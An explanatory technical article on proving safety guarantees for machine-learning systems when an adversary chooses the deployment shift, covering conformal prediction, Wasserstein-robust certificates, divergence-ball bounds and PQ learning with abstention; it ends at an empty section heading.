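# Safety guarantees when an adversary chooses the change in the deployment environment

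## What a safety guarantee promises and what an adversary can change

A safety guarantee is a statement, proved under listed assumptions, that a system will never do a specified bad thing, or will do it at most at a stated rate. Engineers seek such guarantees for lending models, medical predictors, robots and software agents that act through a language model. A certificate is a guarantee that a procedure issues for one system, input or policy. The assumptions usually concern the deployment environment, meaning everything outside the system that affects its behaviour in use: the inputs it receives, the people and programs around it, physical conditions, the documents it reads, and the hardware and software it runs on.

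A distribution shift occurs when the data a system meets in deployment follow a different probability distribution from the data behind its guarantee. For example, a hospital's patients may grow older, or a factory may replace its cameras. Most shifts are not intended to make the system fail, but an opponent chooses an adversarial shift for that purpose, within stated limits on what the opponent can change. Many guarantees concern average performance, and an opponent has no reason to choose an average case.

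*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, each built from three components. A world model describes how the environment behaves, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The proof applies to the environment as modelled, so it may not cover a change that an adversary makes to the real environment.

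### Bounds on a failure rate

Guarantees differ in where the words "for all" and "with probability" stand, and the order determines which choices an adversary can make without breaking the claim. One common form is a high-probability bound. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, writes it as

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is a random data set, a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is the trained model. The function g measures unsafe behaviour, with values above zero meaning "unsafe"; for example, g could be the model's failure rate minus a tolerance τ. In that example, the guarantee is that for every data distribution P, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of D from P, the model's failure rate under P is at most τ. Thus δ bounds how often the whole procedure of collecting data and training a model produces an unsafe model.

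To obtain the bound, the algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of the data, measures its failure rate on the rest, and adds a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from the true mean, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m) for m held-out cases. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 5% guarantee requires a failure rate of about 1% or less on the held-out cases. If the candidate fails more often than that, the algorithm returns "no solution found", which counts as safe by definition. An algorithm that always returned this would satisfy the formula, but its guarantee would be vacuous, meaning true but of no practical value.

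The guarantee assumes that P, the distribution that produced the data, is also the distribution on which the model must behave safely once deployed. Giguere calls such guarantees "extremely brittle", because any change of distribution makes them useless for ensuring safety after deployment.

### Coverage and conformal prediction

Some systems output a set of possible answers rather than one, such as an interval for a stopping distance or a short list of diagnoses. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to build sets with a chosen coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. An engineer trains a model on part of the data and defines a score that is higher when a proposed answer fits the model's prediction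 less well, commonly the absolute error for numerical predictions. The engineer then computes the score of the true answer in each of N further cases, the calibration set. The threshold is the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where α is the tolerated miss rate and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

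With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the scores are errors in predicted stopping distance and the 90th smallest is 4 metres, the system reports its prediction plus or minus 4 metres.

The proof ranks the new case's score together with the 99 calibration scores, assuming no ties. If the 100 cases were equally likely to have come in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It falls at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces large errors, which lead to a high threshold and wide sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases and α = 0.1, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

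The equal ranks follow from assuming exchangeability, which means that the joint probability distribution of the cases stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly describes exchangeability as a milder condition than independent draws from one distribution. The full claim is that, for every exchangeable distribution, the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set and the new case together.

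That probability is an average over calibration sets, and the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. With 99 independent calibration cases and continuous scores, the standard deviation of the coverage is about three percentage points. An adversary who supplies the hundredth case after learning the threshold can lower coverage far more than that, because a case chosen in response to the other 99 could not equally have appeared anywhere in the sequence. If the adversary can find cases whose scores exceed the threshold, coverage on the cases it supplies falls to zero.

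### Worst-case claims over a declared set

A guarantee can allow for change by listing the environments or distributions over which it holds. In *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) define such a set by specifying which parts of the data distribution may change and which stay fixed. For a diagnostic model, an evaluator might hold the patient population constant and let doctors' habits in ordering blood tests vary up to a limit, called the budget. The method then estimates the model's expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. Because it reweights existing data, it cannot create new kinds of event. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

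Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, turn a worst-case calculation of this kind into a guarantee. The user declares an interval for each group's share of the future population. The algorithm reweights held-out data to imitate each permitted mix, computes an upper bound on unfairness for each, and releases the model only if the largest bound is within a set tolerance. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the model's unfairness stays within that tolerance for every permitted mix. This assumes that each group's share in deployment stays inside its declared interval and that nothing else changes within each group.

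Swapping the order of "with probability" and "for all" would weaken this claim. Suppose a procedure issues certificates for 100 environments, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. For any environment named in advance, the certificate is right with probability 99%. But the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%, so an adversary who can recognise a wrong certificate finds one to exploit 63% of the time. The guarantee for demographic mixes avoids this problem because the algorithm trains and tests on separate data. The worst mix for the trained model depends only on the model, which is fixed before the test data are used, so the bound only has to be correct for that one mix.

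### Invariants kept by an enforcement layer

An enforcement layer is ordinary program code that runs outside a model and permits or refuses each of the model's actions under a fixed policy. Suppose the code refuses every bank transfer above £100. Then no transfer above £100 goes through at any step, whatever the model's inputs and outputs, and this claim involves no probability. A property that holds at every step is called an invariant, and this one holds even if an adversary writes every document the model reads or dictates the model's output.

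The guarantee assumes that every transfer passes through the layer, and that the code and the machine beneath it run as the proof describes. The policy must also rule out the harm that matters. A limit on single transfers may not do this if the model can make a thousand of them. A layer that refused every transfer would also keep the invariant, because there would be no transfers to violate it.

### What moves

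When a model predicts an outcome from an input, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between input and outcome the same. Giguere gives the example of new camera hardware, which alters an image's pixels but not its correct label. Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before, as when an influenza outbreak brings in more patients with the usual symptoms. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) names these as the most popular specific assumptions about shift, partly because they make computation manageable, and notes the criticism that they are too narrow for common tasks. They are even less suitable when an adversary chooses the shift, because the adversary gains nothing by keeping to either restriction.

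Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, and the deployed model can cause it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will return soon after discharge. A high-risk prediction triggers follow-up care, which prevents the return, so the same patient features are now associated with a different outcome.

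People also deliberately change their behavior in response to a model. A patient who knows that high-risk cases receive extra care may exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. Researchers call this strategic classification, and it means that the data distribution in deployment depends on which model the hospital deploys. Last year's patients had no reason to game this year's model, so a test on their data would not reveal this behavior. An adversary uses the same mechanism to cause harm, although this patient only wants more care.

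For robots and vehicles, the dynamics, or the rule by which an action in one physical state leads to the next, can also change. A wet road lengthens the stopping distance even if the camera image barely changes. Finally, the computing platform (the processor, compiler or numerical library) can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reasonably leaves attacks on platforms to traditional cybersecurity in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A safety guarantee must still account for the platform, because a proof about a network's arithmetic applies only if the machine performs that arithmetic.

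### When the adversary moves and what it knows

NIST separates attacks during training from attacks at deployment. Training attacks include poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training data. Deployment attacks include evasion, in which the attacker modifies the input to a finished model, as researchers have done to road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. For a guarantee, it also matters whether the adversary acts before or after the certificate is issued. An adversary who acts beforehand can corrupt the data the engineer uses to compute the bound. One who acts afterwards can study the system and its certificate and, in a task with many steps, respond to each of the system's actions.

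An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and see answers, to white-box access, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and searches for a change that works against it. Real attackers often succeed with less knowledge. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

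How much the adversary's knowledge matters depends on the form of the guarantee. A guarantee that holds for every environment in a declared set still holds when a fully informed adversary chooses from that set. But if a guarantee holds only with some probability over environments, an adversary who knows which ones cause failure can make it completely ineffective by choosing one of them.

### No failures in 1,000 environments

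Suppose a tester draws 1,000 environments independently from a distribution P, runs the system once in each, and sees no failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the corresponding bound on the failure rate for medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for π gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.299% for n = 1,000. Drug-safety staff use the shortcut 3/n, known as the "rule of 3". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that not observing a side effect does not show that a drug is free of it.

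Now suppose P consists of 10,000 equally likely environments, and the system always fails in exactly one of them. Its failure rate is 0.01%, well below the bound, and a system with this flaw passes the 1,000-run test about 90% of the time. An adversary who can choose the environment will choose the bad one, and every run will fail. The bound still holds for P, but it doesn't limit the failure rate under the adversary's distribution, which puts all its weight on that one environment.

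More random testing helps slowly, since the tester would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of meeting the bad environment at least once. No number of draws would turn up an environment that has probability zero under P. Bounds that grow with the adversary's budget cover cases between a fixed P and an adversary who can choose any environment.

Giguere observed the same pattern in experiments on student records. The algorithms trained linear classifiers under five definitions of fairness between the sexes. An optimiser then chose the racial mix of the deployment population, within declared intervals, to make each model as unfair as possible. These intervals let a group with a 20% share end up anywhere between 14% and 44%. Algorithms with ordinary guarantees satisfied them on the original distribution, but on the chosen one they produced unfair models in well over the permitted 5% of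 trials. Algorithms that bounded the worst case over the declared intervals returned models that stayed fair under both distributions, but the models were less accurate and the algorithms needed more data. The version built on Hoeffding's inequality never returned a model, so it trivially produced no unfair ones. The failure rates are rough because each setting had only 25 trials, but the contrast between the two kinds of algorithm recurred under all five definitions.

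### Three ways a guarantee can fail

When a system with a safety guarantee causes harm, there are three possible reasons, which correspond to the components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The first is that an assumption failed. The proof was sound, but deployment did not meet its listed conditions, so the world model was wrong. This is what happens when the adversary picks the one bad environment in 10,000. The second is that the proof or its implementation failed. Deployment met every listed condition and the guaranteed property still broke, which points to the verifier or to the code that was supposed to match the proof. The third is that the property was the wrong one, so harm occurred even though the guarantee held, as with a thousand permitted transfers of £100.

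All three occur in practice. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* attribute bugs in distributed systems with machine-checked proofs to wrong assumptions about unverified parts such as the operating system, to unverified tools, and to specifications that promise too little or too much.

An experiment has to be designed carefully to tell these cases apart. Giguere and colleagues drew both training and deployment data from one fixed population with known probabilities, and made sure that the deployment mix lay within the declared intervals, so only the algorithm could have caused an excess of unfair models. Failures in the field rarely come with that much information, and some are borderline. For example, the same wrong output can result from a failed assumption, if the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the deployed processor rounds, or from a failed implementation,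 if the verifier was supposed to account for rounding and did so incorrectly.

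## What can be proved when the adversary's change is bounded

If a system has no failures in 1,000 environments drawn at random from a distribution P, its failure rate is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only under P. To extend the bound, an engineer declares a set of distributions around P and proves that the failure rate stays below some higher figure for every distribution in the set. The radius of the set is the adversary's budget. Distance from P can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects both what the adversary can change and how fast the bound grows with the budget.

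### From 0.3% to 3% and 2.3%

Let A be the event that the system fails, and let Q be the distribution the adversary picks. If Q makes no event more than 10 times as likely as P does, then Q(A) ≤ 10 × P(A), so a 0.3% bound on P(A) gives a 3% bound on Q(A). This restriction on Q is called a density-ratio cap because it limits the ratio of Q's probability density to P's.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.02, then Q(A) ≤ P(A) + 0.02, so a bound of 0.3% on P(A) gives a bound of 2.3% on Q(A).

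Both bounds hold simultaneously for every Q in the set, even if the adversary chooses Q after reading the certificate, because the only randomness is in the estimate of P(A).

The two budgets permit different attacks. In the earlier example, one of 10,000 equally likely environments always causes failure. Under a density-ratio cap of 10, the adversary can raise that environment's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. Under a total variation budget of 0.02, the adversary can raise it to 2.01%. The cap also rules out environments that have zero probability under P, whereas the total variation budget lets the adversary give them up to 2% of the total probability.

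Subbaswamy and colleagues show that capping the density ratio amounts to letting the adversary pick a subpopulation. With a cap of 10, the adversary can confine the system to the tenth of the original population where it does worst. A total variation budget of 0.02 covers an attacker who supplies 2% of the cases and leaves the rest alone. The system could fail on every case the attacker supplies and still meet the 2.3% bound, so the bound is not enough if a single such failure would be a disaster.

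### Wasserstein distance

Neither measure works well for a small change to every input. If an attacker dims every photograph by 1%, almost every resulting image has probability close to zero under P. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and no useful density-ratio cap holds. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses a distance that accounts for how far the inputs move.

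To compute the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, pair cases drawn from P with cases drawn from Q, and take the average distance within the pairs. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any pairing achieves:

W(P, Q) = min E[d(X, X′)],

where the minimum runs over all joint distributions in which X follows P and X′ follows Q. If an attacker moves one image in ten by a distance of 5 and leaves the others alone, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.5. An attacker can therefore save the budget for the images that are easiest to corrupt. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between cases with different correct labels to infinity, so the attacker can change an image but not its right answer.

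A classifier can lose accuracy even when the Wasserstein distance is small, because a tiny change in the pixels may change its answer. Earlier bounds relied on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. That constant can grow rapidly in deep networks, which makes the bounds weak.

### How randomizing the input gives an accuracy floor

Kumar and colleagues add random noise to each input and run the model once on the result. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and consider two images at distance d with the same correct label. Their noisy versions have overlapping distributions, and the total variation distance between these is

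ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By the total variation argument above, the model's chance of answering correctly differs between the two images by at most ψ(d). This holds for any model, however erratic, because the argument uses only the overlap of the noise.

The next step goes from two images to two distributions. Pair the original cases with the shifted ones in the cheapest way, so that the average distance within pairs is at most ε. The overall accuracy then changes by at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. The curve ψ is concave, meaning that it flattens as d grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ψ(d) is therefore no greater than ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ε). It follows that

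accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ε)

for every Q within Wasserstein distance ε of P, however the attacker divides the budget among the images.

Suppose the randomized model is 90% accurate on the original distribution. Its guaranteed accuracy falls to 86% for a shift of 0.1σ, 70% for 0.5σ, 52% for σ and 22% for 2σ, and reaches zero at about 3.3σ. The loss is largest relative to the original failure rate when failures are rare. If the 1,000 clean runs had come from a randomized system, a shift of only 0.1σ would raise the failure bound from 0.3% to 4.3%. Adding noise makes the guarantee decline more slowly as the shift grows, but it usually lowers accuracy on the original distribution.

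### Experiments with the accuracy floor

Kumar and colleagues computed accuracy floors for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of house-number digits. For each trained model, they used 100,000 samples to estimate its accuracy under noise, took a lower bound with 99.9% confidence and subtracted ψ(ε). This took about 25 seconds per model.

They measured distance by the size of a transformation, so that a visible change could count as small. A colour shift of size 1, for example, doubles the red intensities before the image is rescaled. In one setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on this scale, and the formula limits the loss to four percentage points when the average shift is 1. For brightness and saturation they used uniform noise of width a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a until the loss reaches 100%. With a = 12, a shift of 1.2 causes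 a loss of at most ten points, and there is no guarantee at a shift of 12.

Two of their floors stay constant as the budget grows. In one, the system keeps a single colour channel, chosen at random, and rescales it to full intensity. Rescaling the three channels beforehand doesn't change the result, so ψ is zero, and the best model had a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 at every shift size. In the other, the system rotates the hue by a random angle from the full circle, and the floor was 87.9%. Each certificate covers only its own colour transformation, so neither applies to an attacker who paints over a few pixels.

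For attacks on pixels, the researchers simulated an attacker who found a small change to each image that fooled an undefended model, then skipped the images that needed the largest changes. At the budgets tested, the randomized model's certified minimum accuracy was well above the undefended model's measured accuracy under this attack, so the certificate was not vacuous.

The theorem also applies when the adversary corrupts the training data. "Unlearnable" data sets contain small changes that make a model trained on them accurate on the released data but inaccurate on clean images. If the changes are within budget, accuracy on the poisoned distribution gives a lower bound on accuracy on the clean one. The original attack tunes the changes to all the images together, which makes the samples depend on one another and violates the theorem's conditions. Kumar and colleagues therefore altered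 the attack by first fixing the attacker's model using separate images. An earlier version of the work, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), reports that the randomized model did about equally well on poisoned and clean images, but that its overall accuracy fell substantially.

### Adding a margin to a prediction set

Conformal prediction sets need a different repair. The 4-metre threshold in the stopping-distance example no longer guarantees 90% coverage if an attacker alters the camera image. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) saw coverage fall from 90% to about 30% under attack, and they derived a margin to add to the threshold that restores 90% coverage.

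Let q be the usual threshold, s the score of the true answer on the unaltered case, and s′ its score after the attack. Suppose no change within the budget raises a score by more than M, so s′ ≤ s + M. The system now accepts every answer whose score is at most q + M. Whenever s ≤ q, we have s′ ≤ q + M, so the set contains the true answer. Since s ≤ q with probability at least 90%, coverage under attack is also at least 90%. For example, if the attacker can move the predicted stopping distance by at most 1.5 metres, an interval of plus or minus 5.5 metres is enough to keep 90% coverage.

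The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the calibration data and the threshold, because the inequality holds for each case separately. However, the unaltered case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker who waits for an icy road before altering the image violates that assumption, and the margin does not cover this violation.

An engineer who keeps the 4-metre threshold can still compute a lower bound on coverage under attack. Subtracting the 1.5-metre margin from the threshold leaves 2.5 metres. If 70 of the 99 calibration errors are at most 2.5 metres, coverage under attack is at least 70%.

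For a deep network, M is usually unknown. Gendler and colleagues obtain it by averaging the score over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and applying the inverse of Φ to the average. The result cannot rise by more than δ/σ when the attacker moves the image by δ, so M = δ/σ. Suppose the score is one minus the model's probability for a label, and the ordinary threshold admits labels with an average probability of at least 20%. Allowing for the attack lowers that minimum to 9% when M = 0.5, about 3% when M = 1, and 0.2% when M = 2. Increasing σ reduces M but makes the images harder to classify. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the sets shrank as M rose from 1/8 to 1/2 and grew again beyond that.

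This proof does not fully cover the program that runs, because it concerns the exact average over the noise, while the program estimates that average from 64 or 256 noisy copies. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on the estimation error to future work. RSCP+, an amended algorithm from *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), closes this gap by adding further corrections to the threshold and the scores. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), these corrections often lead to trivial prediction sets, so the guarantee is much less useful in practice.

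*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* avoids the noise by using neural-network verifiers, programs that compute limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. It also describes a relaxed approach that draws changes from a fixed distribution and aims to cover only a proportion of them. This may suit sensor noise, but an adversary can choose one of the changes the guarantee leaves out.

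### Raising the rank instead

The margin M deals with an attacker who alters a case. An attacker may instead change which cases arrive, for example by sending a vehicle onto icy roads more often. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) protects coverage for every distribution in a divergence ball, the set of distributions whose chosen divergence from P is at most ρ. The divergence measures how far the density ratio strays from 1. The chi-squared divergence, for example, is half the mean squared difference between the ratio and 1 under P.

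To reduce coverage, the adversary has to move probability from scores below the threshold to scores above it. Only the total amount moved matters, so the search over all distributions in the ball reduces to a search over one number. If a threshold gives coverage β under P, the worst coverage in the ball is

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. The engineer keeps the same scores but picks a higher rank for the threshold.

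With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90% coverage, the ordinary threshold is the 90th smallest score. Using the 95th smallest instead keeps 90% coverage for radii up to about 0.026, where the adversary can double the frequency of the worst 5% of scores. Using the largest score works up to a radius of about 0.41, where the adversary can make the worst 1% ten times as frequent. Beyond that, no calibration score is high enough to guarantee 90% coverage, so the prediction set must include every possible answer.

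If the true shift exceeds the declared radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. With the threshold at the 95th smallest score and a true shift of 0.1, the formula still gives coverage of about 85%.

A divergence ball does not distinguish between kinds of change. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises Cauchois and colleagues for not separating changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and proposes a finer-grained method that gives smaller prediction sets. An engineer who knows what can change should not have to accept larger sets to protect against everything else.

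### Unknown changes in group proportions

Shifty, a set of fairness algorithms from Giguere and colleagues, uses knowledge of how the population might change. It assumes that only each group's share of the population varies, within declared intervals. A university admissions officer can judge whether one group might grow from 20% to 44% of applicants, but would struggle to judge whether a chi-squared radius of 0.1 is plausible.

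Suppose a model errs on 4% of cases in group A and 12% in group B, and B makes up 20% of the data. The overall error rate is 5.6%. If B can make up anywhere from 14% to 44% of the deployment population, the worst case is 44%, which gives an error rate of 0.56 × 4% + 0.44 × 12% = 7.5%. A density-ratio cap would have to allow a factor of 0.44/0.20 = 2.2 to cover the same range, and the bound would be 2.2 × 5.6% = 12.3%. This bound is higher because the cap also lets the adversary select the hardest cases within each group.

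The algorithm does not know the true error rates, so it estimates the overall rate for each permitted mix by reweighting held-out data. When unsafe behaviour is measured as an average over the whole population, an observation's weight is its group's new share divided by its old share. In the worst mix above, cases from B would have a weight of 2.2 and cases from A a weight of 0.7. When fairness concerns only some cases, such as applicants who would have succeeded, the weights also account for how common those cases are in each group.

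The version that Giguere and colleagues tested relies on two approximations. It calculates its margin for sampling error with Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed observations, and it uses a numerical optimiser to search for the worst mix. If the optimiser misses that mix, the released model may be unfair even though the deployment population stays within the declared intervals. Even with an exact implementation, the guarantee could fail if an assumption were false, for instance because a coaching company taught only one group's applicants to game the entrance exam.

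### The dispute over the budget

The main objection to all these guarantees is that nobody can verify the adversary's budget in advance. A calibration set describes past cases, and a future adversary may act differently. Gendler and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction sets may lose coverage if the attack exceeds the assumed limit, and they regard divergences as notoriously difficult to estimate. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of divergence and radius a "longstanding problem". They also cite a study in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures, and found that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. Nobody was attacking those models, so even a careful engineer may underestimate an ordinary shift.

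Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating the radius from variation in the existing data. Their method searches for large regions of the input space where the model's scores are poor, and picks a radius that preserves coverage there. One version samples directions in which the inputs might shift and protects most of them. Another fits a regression to find the worst direction, but recovers it only under strong assumptions. This approach is sensible for natural change but much weaker against an adversary, who can choose an unprotected direction or a kind of input that the data never contained.

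The best reply is to publish the bound as a function of the adversary's budget. The reader can then see how large a change would make the guarantee useless, and need only judge whether an attacker could make a change that large. The table shows this relationship for the 0.3% failure bound. The last row assumes that the 1,000 runs used a system with Gaussian input noise of standard deviation σ.

| Measure of the budget | Budget at which the bound reaches 5% | Budget at which it reaches 100% |
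|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap | 17 | 334 |
| Total variation distance | 0.047 | 0.997 |
| Chi-squared radius | 0.37 | 167 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.12σ | 5.9σ |

The guarantee is vacuous at the budgets in the last column, but it stops being useful at much smaller ones. If an operator can tolerate 5% failures, the total variation bound is no help once an attacker controls one case in twenty. In the example with 10,000 environments, an attacker who always picks the bad one needs a density ratio of 10,000, about 30 times the ratio at which the density ratio bound reaches 100%.

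An engineer can sometimes derive the total variation budget from a rule that the system enforces, rather than guess it. For example, an online service can limit the share of requests it accepts from unverified accounts. This works only if an attacker cannot verify accounts or influence the other users.

In some cases the system's own actions cause the shift, and the engineer can calculate its size. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car whose driving plan affects how pedestrians move. They assume a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car and multiply it by the difference between the old and new plans to set the margin M. This replaces a guessed budget with a calculated one, but the calculation relies on the assumed limit, which a pedestrian who wants to cause a crash could exceed.

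A published curve also leaves open which distance measure to use, and that choice can matter more than the guaranteed figure. The 87.1% floor for colour shifts holds however large the shift, but it does not cover a sticker on a road sign.

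## What can be proved when the adversary may choose any environment

Most of the bounds in the previous section weaken as the adversary's budget grows, and they become vacuous when the budget is unlimited. An engineer who wants a guarantee against every possible environment must either let the system decline to answer some cases or accept a guarantee that covers only the long-run average.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

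*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise abnormal lung scans from scans made before 2019, none of which shows COVID-19. Two worlds could have identical scans and labels up to that date, but differ in whether a certain new pattern is a sign of disease or harmless. The training procedure would produce the same model in both worlds because the training data are the same. If that model calls the new pattern normal, it is wrong in the world where the pattern is a sign of disease, and if it calls the pattern abnormal, it is wrong in the other. A model that guesses at random is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

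An adversary who can choose any environment will send only scans with that pattern. More scans from the old distribution would not help, since none would contain the pattern. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) states the argument for any class of rules. If two rules fit all the training data but disagree on a new case, no learner can guarantee a correct answer on that case, because either rule may be the true one.

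Mistakes on familiar kinds of input are a second problem, because an adversary who finds one can trigger it indefinitely, just as the adversary could keep choosing the one bad environment in 10,000.

The two-worlds argument does not apply to a property that the system can check without information about its surroundings. A £100 limit on transfers holds in both worlds, because the code that enforces it only has to read the amount.

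### PQ learning

A very cautious system would answer only where every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee correct answers on more cases than this. But Kalai and Kanade (2021) point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that such a system may abstain on every case even when the distribution has not changed.

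Goldwasser and colleagues therefore allow a small error rate. In their framework, PQ learning, P is the training distribution and Q is the deployment distribution, which can be anything. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It returns a classifier and a region in which to use it, and it rejects every case outside the region. The guarantee is

Pr( rej(P) + err(Q) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

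where err(Q) is the probability that a case from Q is accepted and misclassified, and rej(P) is the probability that a case from P is rejected.

The guarantee counts rejections under the old distribution, P, because no useful limit on rejections holds for every Q. If Q consists entirely of new patterns, the right response is to reject everything. However, the rejection rate under Q is at most rej(P) plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If an attacker supplies 2% of the cases and rej(P) is 1%, the system rejects at most 3% of all cases.

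An example shows why the system needs unlabelled deployment cases. Suppose a machine is in danger when its temperature lies in one unknown interval, and all the training readings are safe. The dangerous interval must fall in a gap between neighbouring training readings. The system looks at 1,000 deployment readings, declines to classify those in any gap that contains more than 10 of them, and answers "safe" everywhere else. It makes at most 10 errors, because the dangerous interval lies inside a single gap. Without the deployment readings, the system could not identify which gap an adversary would fill.

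### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to other classes of rules. It works as follows.

1. Train a classifier h that makes no mistakes on n labelled training cases.
2. Collect n unlabelled deployment cases.
3. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training case and disagrees with h on as many of the accepted deployment cases as possible.
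4. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the deployment cases, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

In practice, the search in step 3 maximises a score equal to the share of deployment cases on which the rival disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training cases on which it does. A single disagreement on the training data lowers the score by more than disagreement on all the deployment data could raise it, so the search never selects a rival that disagrees with h on any training case.

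The proof that errors are rare treats the true rule as one of the candidates. The true rule agrees with h on all the training data, since h makes no mistakes there. If h were wrong on accepted cases making up more than a share ε of the deployment cases, the true rule would qualify as a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. The bound on rejections starts from the training cases, which the algorithm never rejects because no rival disagrees with h on them. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the deployment cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds and therefore few rivals. Since there are few rivals and fresh cases from P resemble the training cases, the algorithm rarely rejects a fresh case either.

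The bound depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules with nine inputs, d is 10. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the deployment cases and the share of unaltered cases that the system wrongly rejects are each at most

ε = √( (2d/n) log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

This guarantee holds for every set of deployment cases that an adversary can build, even if the adversary knows the training data, the true rule, h and the algorithm's code. The algorithm limits the adversary's advantage by choosing the rejected region last. If the adversary changes tactics afterwards, the engineer has to run the algorithm again on the new cases. The method therefore suits systems that work in batches. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector daily and flagging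 the rejected images for inspection.

Kalai and Kanade get a stronger bound by assigning a fixed loss to each abstention. Their algorithm chooses abstentions that minimise the worst average loss over all rules that fit the training data. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of α, the average loss is at most α times the share of altered cases, plus (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n. An engineer who knew which cases the adversary had altered, and abstained on those, would get the same bound. The table compares the two methods for d = 10, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, with an adversary who alters 10% of the deployment cases.

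| Cases of each kind (n) | Rejectron: bound on errors, and on wrong rejections | Rejectron: bound on average cost | Kalai and Kanade: bound on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16.9% | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.0% |

Rejectron's bound shrinks only as the square root of d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can do better in general, and that a small bound requires many cases of both kinds. Kalai and Kanade avoid this limit because they bound a single combined cost and don't separately bound rejections under P.

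### What abstention requires

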